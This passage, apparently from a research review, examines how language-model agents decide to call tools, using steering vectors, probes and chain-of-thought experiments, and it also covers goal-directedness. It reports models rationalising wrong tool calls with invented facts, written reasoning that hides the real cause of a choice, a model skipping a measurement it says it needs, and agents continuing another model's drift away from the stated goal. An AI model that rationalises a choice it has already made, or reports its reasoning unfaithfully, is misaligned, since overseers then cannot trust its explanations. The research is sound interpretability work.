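Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the state at a single position. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 78% of the separation. The researchers analysed them with transcoders, substitute networks that approximate a block's output as a sum of contributions from separate features. People can label a feature by looking at the prompts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely.

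Features more active after analysis verbs contributed about twice as much to the separation as those more active after execution verbs. Most features in the largest labelled group suppressed tool calls. One was most active on requests to "discuss" or "explore" and made words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing" more likely. The tool-call vector is therefore mostly this suppression with its sign reversed.

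To check that the features affect behaviour, the researchers switched off the five that most strongly suppress tool calls, leaving the requests unchanged. The rate of tool calls on analysis requests rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead switched off random features matched by layer, the rate was 2.5%. Switching off the five features closed only about 9% of the gap between the two kinds of state, which implies that much of the suppression is spread across other features.

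A broader intervention had a larger effect, raising the call rate on analysis requests to 95%. The researchers replaced these requests' feed-forward outputs at all four layers with those from the matching execution requests. They then reset just the state's position along the tool-call vector at layer 24, and the call rate fell to zero. These layers seem to start or stop calls almost entirely through that position.

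Gong and colleagues interpret the suppressing features as a signal that no tool is needed. But they identified the features by changing verbs, so the features might equally signal that the user wants an explanation. In their prompts, the two occur together. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the verb "write" and replacing the file tool with a weather lookup. If the same features became active, they would be responding to the tool's irrelevance and not only to the wording of the request.

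A model that calls tools by default and suppresses some of those calls may or may not be deciding. A developer who supplies a tool usually expects the model to use it, so starting from "call" and looking for reasons not to could be a sensible procedure. It counts as evaluated choice only if those reasons include what the tool would do.

### Why one vector fits both accounts

The tool-call vector may play a role like that of the nerves to the thigh muscle. A doctor's tap below the kneecap and a decision to kick a ball both move the leg through those nerves, and stimulating them directly also moves it. Similarly, if every route to a tool call passes through the vector, then changing it will start or stop calls whether the model has compared its options or responded to a cue.

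*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives some reason to think so. Across three models and four types of task, it finds that the most effective steering vectors come from states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour, and that the behaviour's appearance in the source text is not enough to explain their effect. Gong and colleagues took their vector from such a state, at the last position before the reply, so it may mostly represent that a call is coming and contain little information about why.

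Steering can still provide evidence about evaluation if it affects some questions more than others. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* derives a vector without using verbs, by comparing the requests on which a model is most and least likely to open a call. One test used questions about well-known and obscure subjects, ranked by Wikipedia page views. Without steering, Qwen3-4B hardly ever searched, and its tendency to open a call was nearly the same for both groups. With the vector added, it searched mostly on questions about obscure subjects, which it usually could not answer from memory.

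The researchers added the same vector for every question, so the difference in tool calls between questions must have come from the rest of the model's state. That state evidently contained something related to what the model knew, but this information influenced calls only once steering had raised the overall tendency to make them. The model may only have been recognising familiar names, but even that would be a rough estimate of whether it needed a tool.

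A related test shows that a request's position along the vector doesn't fully determine the call in every model. The researchers set all requests to the same position and varied it, instead of shifting each request along the vector. Gemma 4 E4B's call rate rose from 1% to 100%. Qwen3-4B's rose only from 1% to 16%, although ordinary steering had raised it to 82%. The researchers suggest that fixing the position discards differences between requests that normally help produce a call.

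### Whether to call and which tool to call

All of these vectors control whether the model calls a tool, but they have much less effect on which tool it calls. When steering raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%, the model used web search for all of its calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99% of those on maths problems, and Python for 90% of those on text and date puzzles. A mechanism that starts calls by default could therefore coexist with more careful selection among tools.

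*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* examines that selection. The prompts listed 15 tools and already contained the start of a call, so the models wrote no reasoning and only had to name a tool. For each tool, the researchers averaged the model's state over a few requests that needed it. The difference between two of these averages gives a vector that should move the model from one tool to the other:

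d = average state for the new tool − average state for the old tool.

In tests of eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding 0.7 times this vector switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 cases, depending on the model. Without the vector, the models named that tool in at most 1% of cases.

The researchers made these changes at the last layer, where a vector might simply make the first token of the new name more likely. To test whether it did more, they built a second vector from only the weights that produce the tools' names. At the last layer, the second vector worked at least as well as the first, but in the middle layers of the three models they studied most closely, the first switched more calls. These models had therefore determined part of the choice before selecting the words for it.

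The models' activations may reflect little more than the topic of the request. A separate program that saw only the request could identify the right tool about as well as the activations could. Steering also never switched a call between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose average states were nearly the same. But topic can't be the whole explanation, because when all the tools concerned airline bookings, steering still switched 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B.

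Calls were also more likely to be wrong when the model's state for a request was about equally close to the average states for two tools. That would happen if the model compared two options that seemed almost equally good, or if the request activated two learned associations of similar strength.

### A gap between needing and calling

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for a representation inside the model of whether it needs a tool. They had each model attempt every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model on any question it failed at least once. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded when each model called the tool.

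A mismatch is either a call the model didn't need or a needed call it didn't make. The call rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Arithmetic: mismatches | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Facts: mismatches | Called when needed | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 76% | 45% | 31.1% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 30% | 15% | 41.8% | 40% | 34% |
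| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 26% | 14% | 30.8% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.0% | 25% | 31% | 32.8% | 26% | 17% |

Despite the mismatches, in seven of the eight comparisons the models called the tool more often when they needed it. The exception is Llama 3.2 3B, which used the calculator less often on problems it needed help with than on those it could solve alone.

Some mismatches are also easier to justify than others. Over 90% of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches were unnecessary calculator calls, which the task didn't penalize. It is harder to justify Llama 3.2 3B skipping the calculator on 1,559 problems that it couldn't reliably solve. The definition of need is also strict. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so some "needed" calls would have helped very little.

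Cheng and colleagues then trained two probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether it would call the tool. The researchers took the direction in which each probe's prediction rises fastest and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the last layers at the final token, where the model selects its next word, the similarity was close to 0. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

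Cheng and colleagues also sorted the mismatches by where the error first appeared. In most cases, the need probe was right and the model's action went against it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". *ASA* (2026) reports a similar gap and attributes it partly to the model having to produce an exact string of text before software will recognise a call.

The small cosine between the two probes' directions is partly another measure of the mismatch between when the models needed the tool and when they called it, so it can't by itself explain what caused that mismatch. If each model had called the tool exactly when it needed it, both probes would have been trained on identical labels and ended up with the same direction. Need and calls were only loosely related, so the directions had to differ. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles by default,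 which makes the cosine small.

The claim that the models encode when they need a tool also depends on whether the probe beats a simple rule. Cheng and colleagues used the probe to control the calls, forcing one whenever it predicted a need and blocking one otherwise. On held-out arithmetic problems, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4%. But the model needed the calculator for only 14% of all the problems, so never calling it would have reduced mismatches to about 14%. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing because that model needed the calculator on 41% of problems, so neither always calling nor never calling would have done well. The probe reduced its mismatches from 37.8% to 14.8%.

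Cheng and colleagues also steered the models along the direction of the action probe, which corrected between 66% and 100% of mistaken actions. They did not steer along the direction of the need probe, and they describe its results as correlational. They argue that doing so would not be meaningful because no output faithfully shows how a model assesses its own needs. But it could still show whether the model uses the information. On the decision view, steering a model's state toward need should make a call more likely, and the effect should be weaker when the available tool can't help.

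### Need or difficulty

Like the probe by Sun and colleagues, this need probe might partly be detecting how hard a question looks. Cheng and colleagues point out that it worked better on arithmetic, where the expression shows how hard the problem is, than on factual questions, where the wording reveals little about difficulty. On arithmetic, the need probe for Llama 3.1 70B reached a moderate standard of accuracy at 86% of the layers and positions they tested, compared with 40% on factual questions. The action probe reached that standard at 90% or more on both.

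The concern extends beyond these two studies. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most studies that predict a model's success from its activations don't control for problem difficulty, even though difficulty can also be predicted from those activations.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) provides a partial answer. It compares how hard a question is for people with how often the model succeeds on it. Probes could predict both from activations recorded before the model began its answer, and the two predictions contained different information. The probes also outperformed simpler predictions based on a question's words or length. Models therefore seem to represent something about their own chances of success, beyond how hard a question is for people.

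To know whether a probe has found such information, researchers need to compare its performance with that of a prediction from surface cues alone. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) makes this comparison for a different property, whether one tool call depends on the result of another. A classifier that used only the order of the calls, the tools' names and overlaps in wording reached an AUROC of 0.830. A probe on Qwen3-32B's activations scored 0.039 higher, at about 0.87. Surface cues account for most of that score, so the score alone is not proof of rich internal knowledge.

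### Reading the signal through labelled features

Researchers can also examine which features a probe relies on. Tatsat and Shater (2026) did this at the bank Barclays in *Beyond the Black Box*, aiming to monitor an agent's tool decisions before it acts. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. A probe then used these features to predict whether the next step required a tool.

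The probe was right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. In one financial conversation, it gave a probability of 0.85 when the user asked about upcoming stock-market listings and 0.20 on a follow-up step that required no new data. Probes on the original activations were more accurate (81.8% and 81.0%). Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because the labelled features let an auditor see what a warning was based on.

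The features give reason for caution. The five most important ones for GPT-OSS responded to mathematical expressions, numerical data, legal and formal language, sequences of numbers, and measurements. These are plausible signs that a request calls for data or a calculation, but none of them concerns what the model can do without a tool. The label "tool required" also came from the next action in recorded transcripts rather than from the model's own failures, so the probe learned to predict when a tool call usually comes next.

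Two results suggest that the probe tracks what the task requires more closely than what the model is about to do. The probe identified 74% of held-out steps that required a tool. In a separate run with GPT-OSS, it flagged about 75% of the required calls that the model failed to make. If the signal it detects normally caused the call, that signal should have been weaker when no call followed. In the same run, the model missed 34.2% of required calls but named the right tool in 90.8% of the calls it made, which indicates that it had more trouble making required calls than choosing the tool.

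Tatsat and Shater tested the features' importance by setting some of them to zero. Removing the top ten reversed the probe's prediction on four of ten steps for GPT-OSS, while removing the top 200 reversed it on one of ten for Gemma. This altered the probe's input without changing how the model ran, so the experiment can't show that the features influence the model's tool calls. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this. Changing the features while the model generates its response could show such an influence, but they leave that experiment to future work.

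## Does written reasoning make the choice or justify it?

Before it acts, a reasoning model often writes several hundred tokens of what looks like deliberation about what the user wants and which tool might help. If the tool call depended on this chain of thought, we could read the decision directly instead of searching the model's activations. But a model with reasoning off has a tool-call vector before it writes anything, so a reasoning model might also have chosen a call before it starts writing and use the text only to justify it.

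### Predicting the call before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, giving two small open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks. When2Call mixes requests that need a tool with others that need a direct answer, a question back to the user or an admission that no available tool can help. The set from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) combines simple tool tasks with requests that none of the available tools fit. The researchers recorded whether each model called a tool, then trained linear probes to predict this from its activations before, during and at the end of its reasoning.

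Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Their predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. The early and final readings agreed in over 80% of cases, whereas unrelated readings would agree about half the time if the model called a tool on half of the requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same dip and recovery, but its early readings agreed with the final ones less often.

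The dip may not mean the model became less certain. A few words into its reasoning, a model is usually restating the request, and its activations at that token may mostly reflect those words. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes reading one token at a time did little better than chance at predicting a reasoning model's final answer, while probes that pooled information from all the text so far succeeded.

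The near-perfect reading at the end is also weak evidence of a decision, because the model is then about to write the call or reply. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the text named a wrong answer, a probe could identify that answer 97% of the time, but the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. In Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, however, the eventual answer was the easier one to identify. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the early reading of tool calls, because the call is usually still hundreds of tokens away.

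### Steering a model that reasons

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the tool call by building a steering vector from the activations just before the reasoning and adding or subtracting it while the model ran. They tried each direction on 100 held-out requests. The table shows the share of choices that flipped at the greatest steering strength.

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Calls suppressed | Calls injected |
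|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated task, judging statements true or false, flipped no choices, so the effect is specific to tool calls. It is also uneven. On When2Call, tripling the steering strength raised the share of GLM-Z1-9B's calls that the researchers could suppress only from 10% to 11%. With reasoning on, the weakest steering flipped between 3% and 29% of choices.

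The flips also don't show that the early signal alone determined the call. The researchers applied the vector while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so the vector could have altered the reasoning or directly made the token that opens a call more likely. Steering only until the reasoning starts would distinguish these possibilities.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on. It should have been harder to steer if the chain of thought were an independent check on the initial tendency. One explanation is that each steered sentence becomes a premise for the next, so the text helps to produce the flip. Another is that a longer output gives the steering vector more tokens to act on.

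The choices that flipped had probably been closer decisions to begin with. In all eight comparisons with reasoning on, the model had originally written more about the requests where its choice flipped than about those where it didn't. For example, in the test that injected calls on When2Call, Qwen3-4B's original reasoning had averaged 420 tokens for the requests where its choice flipped and 158 for the rest.

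### Talking itself into a call

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool is `set_volume`, which adjusts the playback volume. Without steering, the model reasons that the tool can't play a song and tells the user so. The early probe's estimated probability of a tool call was 0.16.

With the vector added, the model again writes, correctly, that the user wants music and not a change of volume. It then suggests that the request must be for `set_volume` because that is the available function. Despite its earlier objection, it concludes, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and makes the call.

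Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on 161 injected calls. In 156 of these, the reasoning either invented facts or user intentions, or acknowledged a problem and dismissed it with a weak argument. They also agreed on 88 suppressed calls, of which 32 involved visible wavering, 29 much longer deliberation, and 23 a fluent argument for not calling. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model dwelt on whether the city needed a state, wrote almost three times as much as before steering, and asked the user for more details.

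Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this as rationalisation, which fits the Baby Shark case well. But many injected calls could hardly have looked like anything but rationalisation, because there is no sound argument for calling a tool when none fits the request. Any text that leads to a call in that situation has to contain an invention or a bad inference.

### What early commitment leaves open

These results are evidence that these models don't usually decide whether to call a tool in their written reasoning. The models may still have compared the request with the tools before writing, because a model processes the request and every tool description through all of its layers before it produces its first reasoning token. Similarly, a person can see at once that a volume control won't play a song and explain why afterwards.

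There is some evidence that this processing includes an assessment of need. The need probes that Sun and colleagues trained at the same point still worked among tasks of the same difficulty level, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96. But those tasks differed in type, so the probes may partly have detected kinds of task that the model tends to fail.

When the early and final readings disagree, the reasoning may have changed the choice, although some disagreements may be errors by the early probe. Running the same prompt several times would help tell these apart. The activations before the reasoning are the same on every run, so if the model calls a tool on some runs and not on others, the difference must arise in what it writes.

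Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, argue that the mistaken choice to call a tool when none suits the request forms during reasoning. They tested how well probes of a model's internal activity predicted these errors in Qwen3 models with reasoning on. They measured the probes by average precision, which is near 1 if the prompts a probe ranks highest are nearly all real errors. Average precision rose from 0.08 before the reasoning to 0.68 at the end for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.67 to 1.00 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Failures to make a needed call were much easier to predict in advance, with an average precision of 0.81 to 0.93 across four model sizes.

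This is compatible with the earlier result. A probe can predict most calls in advance because most requests are clear, and still miss the few where reasoning leads the model to make a mistaken call. But the evidence about mistaken calls is limited. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B made mistaken calls on under 1% of prompts, and for the 8-billion-parameter model AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.74 even though average precision rose. The final reading may also partly detect a call the model is about to write.

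Models don't always commit early, either. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Through three quarters of the reasoning, probes on the model's activations reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end, they reached 0.976. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped models after one reasoning step and asked for an answer. On questions the models eventually got right, they had the correct answer at that point less than 5% of the time.

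### Turning reasoning on and off

If written reasoning only justified a settled choice, switching it off should make little difference to tool selection. Researchers have compared models with and without it on several kinds of task. Ke and colleagues counted mistaken and missed calls. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gave models a request and one irrelevant tool, then counted false tool use. *ToolSearcher* (2026) had models search a library of 16,464 functions and list the ones a task needed. It scored them by F1, which is high when a model lists most of the needed functions and few others.

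*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a 27-billion-parameter model trained for Korean businesses. The model had to follow a written policy to choose among seven actions, including answering, asking for a missing fact, calling one or several tools, and refusing.

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken calls (lower is better) | Qwen3-4B | 29.7% | 0.7% |
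| Missed calls (lower is better) | Qwen3-4B | 17.3% | 19.1% |
| False use with an irrelevant tool (lower is better) | Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| False use with an irrelevant tool (lower is better) | Qwen3-32B | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| F1 for listing the needed functions | Qwen3-14B | 0.443 | 0.392 |
| F1 for listing the needed functions | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 | 0.268 |
| F1 for listing the needed functions | Qwen3-32B | 0.423 | 0.388 |
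| Right action under an unfamiliar policy | Korean business model, 27B | 70.7% | 88.0% |
| Right action under a familiar policy | Korean business model, 27B | 94.1% | 93.5% |

Reasoning changes what models do but doesn't reliably improve it. Comparing a model with and without reasoning also doesn't isolate the effect of the written text, because the model may have learned different tool-calling habits for each mode.

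The results for mistaken calls and false tool use seem to conflict. Ke and colleagues counted only properly formatted calls after the reasoning, while Yin and colleagues used a language model as a judge and also counted replies that falsely indicated a tool had been used. Yin and colleagues also prompted reasoning models to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged calls that a neutral prompt would not.

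Yin and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on the same tool tasks, and required only one copy to reason before acting. The rate of wrongly using an irrelevant tool rose from 54.7% to 63.6% in the copy without reasoning and to 100% in the copy with it. They attribute the gap to the reasoning step. But the copy that reasoned also received a much higher reward on its training tasks (0.45 against 0.28), so it may simply have more thoroughly learned the habit of using tools.

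The business model's results best support the idea that reasoning can make the choice. On unfamiliar policies, reasoning added 17.3 percentage points when the rest of the output stayed the same. On familiar ones, the researchers detected no difference between a version that reasoned, writing a median of 542 tokens, and one that wrote a single token, though these two versions also differed in output format. This pattern is what the scale between habit and evaluation predicts.

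### Whether the text reports the real causes

A chain of thought can affect a choice and still misdescribe it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists several conditions for faithful reasoning, including that the conclusion depends on the steps and that the text discloses every critical cause. The Baby Shark text may meet the first condition, if its bad argument helped produce the call, but it fails the second because it leaves out the vector.

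To test disclosure, researchers often add a hint to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and training method predicted it better than size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though it used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

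These tests concern answers to questions. To test tool selection the same way, researchers could add praise to one tool's description, find the cases where the praise changes which tool the agent calls, and check whether the agent's written reasoning mentions the praise.

Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even if it omits one of the answer's causes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters that had no special training in reasoning. Replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the text. But when the chain of thought was replaced with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on an anachronism-spotting task. A model can thus have an answer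 before it writes its reasoning and still give a different one because of the text.

The same method would work for tool calls. An experimenter could give the steered Baby Shark reasoning to an unsteered copy of Qwen3-4B and see whether the copy sets the volume. If it does, the text is enough to produce the call without the steering vector.

### Larger models

The direct evidence of early tool decisions in reasoning models comes from small open models. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models with 4 and 9 billion parameters but only probed their 20-billion-parameter model. Ke and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters. For much larger models, the closest evidence concerns answers to multiple-choice questions.

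Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the final answer from near the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both kinds of prediction started near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, so the model seems to have worked out its answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the two was larger, but still smaller than on general-knowledge questions.

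Larger models may commit to an answer early more often, because more questions are easy for them. In DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained to imitate it, probes could generally decode the answer earlier in the larger models. If tool calls follow the same pattern, a frontier model would settle routine calls before it starts writing and use its reasoning mainly for unusual ones.

Researchers have mostly reported behavioural results on how larger models use tools with reasoning on and off. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complex constraints, most models did better with reasoning on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning recovered from a failed query by adjusting the query's parameters. With reasoning, it changed several parameters at once on each attempt and never found the answer. *CCTU* also found that some models became more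 confident in a wrong first solution as they reasoned, and then failed to correct it when the tool's results conflicted with it.

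## Does a goal organise a whole sequence of calls?

A single call, such as the email to Kevin, is weak evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the email program returns an error because Kevin's address no longer exists. An agent with the goal of informing Kevin might look up a new address, try a messaging tool or ask the user. These actions have little in common except that each could help inform Kevin. If the agent sends the same email again, or reports success anyway, the goal explains less of what it does.

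### Predicting the next tool without the goal

Many sequences of calls are regular enough for a simple program to predict part of them. Jia and Li (2025), in *AutoTool*, collected 6,014 calls from an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. They measured uncertainty about the next tool as entropy:

H = − Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the tools,

where p is the probability of each tool. An entropy of H bits is as uncertain as a choice among 2ᴴ equally likely tools.

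| What the predictor knows | Entropy in bits | Equally likely tools |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common each tool is | 3.50 | 11.3 |
| The previous tool | 2.52 | 5.7 |
| The previous two tools | 1.93 | 3.8 |

After `go_to`, for example, the next call was `look_around` in 88.7% of cases. The last entropy figure is probably too low, because 6,014 calls spread over hundreds of possible pairs leave few examples of each.

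Jia and Li call this regularity "tool usage inertia", and their program AutoTool uses it to skip some runs of the model. AutoTool counts how often one tool has followed another, then scores each candidate tool on those counts and on how well its description matches the agent's latest written thought. If the best score is high enough and AutoTool can fill in the arguments, it makes the call itself. Jia and Li capped these calls at 30% of all operations and never allowed two in a row.

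The next table gives results for Llama 4 Scout in two kinds of agent. ReAct writes a thought before each call, and Reflexion also writes comments on its failures. Progress is the share of a task's subgoals that the agent reached.

| Agent and environment | Model runs per task, without → with AutoTool | Progress, without → with AutoTool |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, ALFWorld | 24.1 → 20.4 | 0.394 → 0.531 |
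| ReAct, ScienceWorld | 23.3 → 17.8 | 0.716 → 0.708 |
| ReAct, academic database | 7.6 → 6.3 | 0.901 → 0.895 |
| Reflexion, ALFWorld | 30.7 → 23.7 | 0.481 → 0.453 |
| Reflexion, ScienceWorld | 24.9 → 19.5 | 0.730 → 0.712 |
| Reflexion, academic database | 8.9 → 7.1 | 0.917 → 0.923 |

AutoTool saved 15% to 25% of model runs in most cases, with little effect on progress. The large gain in the first row probably comes from a routine that Jia and Li added for ReAct, which lists the available actions after repeated failures. They didn't add it for Reflexion, whose progress in ALFWorld fell slightly.

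None of this shows that the model itself works from habit. Anyone who enters an unfamiliar room looks around, and anyone following a recipe cracks the eggs before whisking them. To separate habit from the natural order of a task, one would have to measure

H(next tool | goal, situation) − H(next tool | goal, situation, previous tool).

If the goal and the situation determine the next call, the difference is zero, however regular the sequence looks. A positive difference would mean that the previous tool independently influences the next call. Jia and Li didn't measure this difference.

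AutoTool's mistakes illustrate what pure habit looks like. After the agent walked to a sink, the program tried to open it, because opening usually follows walking to a container. In ALFWorld, only about 29% of AutoTool's attempts to complete a call for the ReAct agent succeeded, compared with about 50% in ScienceWorld and 74% in the academic database. Even so, progress in ScienceWorld hardly changed, so the model could apparently continue its task after calls it hadn't chosen. Most of the failed calls probably only wasted a step.

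### The same goal in a different grid

A better test changes the situation but keeps the goal the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B this way. The model saw a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time, reasoning before each move. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids (7 by 7) to 79% on the largest (15 by 15). Walls had a larger effect than grid size, with the share falling from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes.

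The researchers then rotated or mirrored the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. Each change requires different moves but leaves the task equally hard. They found no statistically significant difference in performance. A memorised sequence such as "right, right, down" would have failed on the mirrored grid, so the model must have adapted its moves to the goal's position.

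Further tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but three quarters of those went towards the key. In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

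That last preference only decides between equally good options, so the detours in the second version are better evidence of a learned association, perhaps from games in which keys usually matter. The association was weak, though, because the model still reached the goal in 99% of those runs.

Probes gave some idea of what the model represented. Before the model reasoned, a probe could identify the contents of about 75% of squares and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. After reasoning, accuracy on squares fell to 60%, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The exact first five moves were slightly easier to predict before reasoning than after, but even then the probe got them right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but a probe that had learned only that moves tend to repeat would also beat that.

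On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map that the probes decoded from the model's activations, so the model may often have pursued the right goal with a faulty map. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because there are only four possible moves. The researchers also couldn't change the model's moves by altering its activations at a single layer, so they haven't shown that it uses the map.

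### Using the abilities it has

Poor results can thus come from a lack of ability, not from a weak hold on the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure that tries to remove this confusion. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result).

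A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three to five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% each time. To find out how well the model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the tower it would have built with estimates that accurate. The figures below are invented.

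| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tower from two random blocks | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Tower its measuring ability allows | 17.0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Tower it builds | 16.4 cm | 16.0 cm |
| GD | 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1.0 |

Agent A builds the taller tower but is less goal-directed, because it could have done better.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. None ran in a reasoning mode, but they could write out their thoughts before acting. Most fell short of full goal-directedness; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

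The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that the measure captures something stable, though it is less certain what. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring may be trading accuracy against effort, as people do. Stopping would then be an evaluated choice, but it would serve more than the stated goal. The method also relies on a model showing its full ability when given a single small task.

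### Keeping to a goal over many steps

To pursue a goal over many calls, a model must keep track of it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) examined how Qwen2.5-Coder-32B does this without a chain of thought. Their prompts listed two to four programming subtasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found a signal for the next subtask in the model's activations. Three tokens before the model began to implement that subtask, they could translate the signal into a correct description in over 90% of cases. When they copied the signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++. The signal therefore specifies a goal that the model can achieve in different ways.

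The model seems to keep looking up the subtask in the prompt rather than carrying this signal forward from token to token. When the researchers changed what 250 of its attention heads read from the prompt, the model switched to the substituted subtask in 94% of cases. When they did the same with 250 randomly chosen heads, it switched in 0.2%.

The model was easily diverted from the subtask. Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote the first few characters of the code and let the model continue. It completed the subtask 97% of the time after a helpful start, 63% after a harmless but useless one such as "0 +", and 15% after a misleading one. This is a harsh test, because the model could not delete what they had written or think before continuing.

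If a model recovers its goal by rereading the text in front of it, earlier actions in that text may compete with the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt told agents to maximise profit, while other messages urged them to reduce emissions. Over 30 steps, the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted towards the wrong goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

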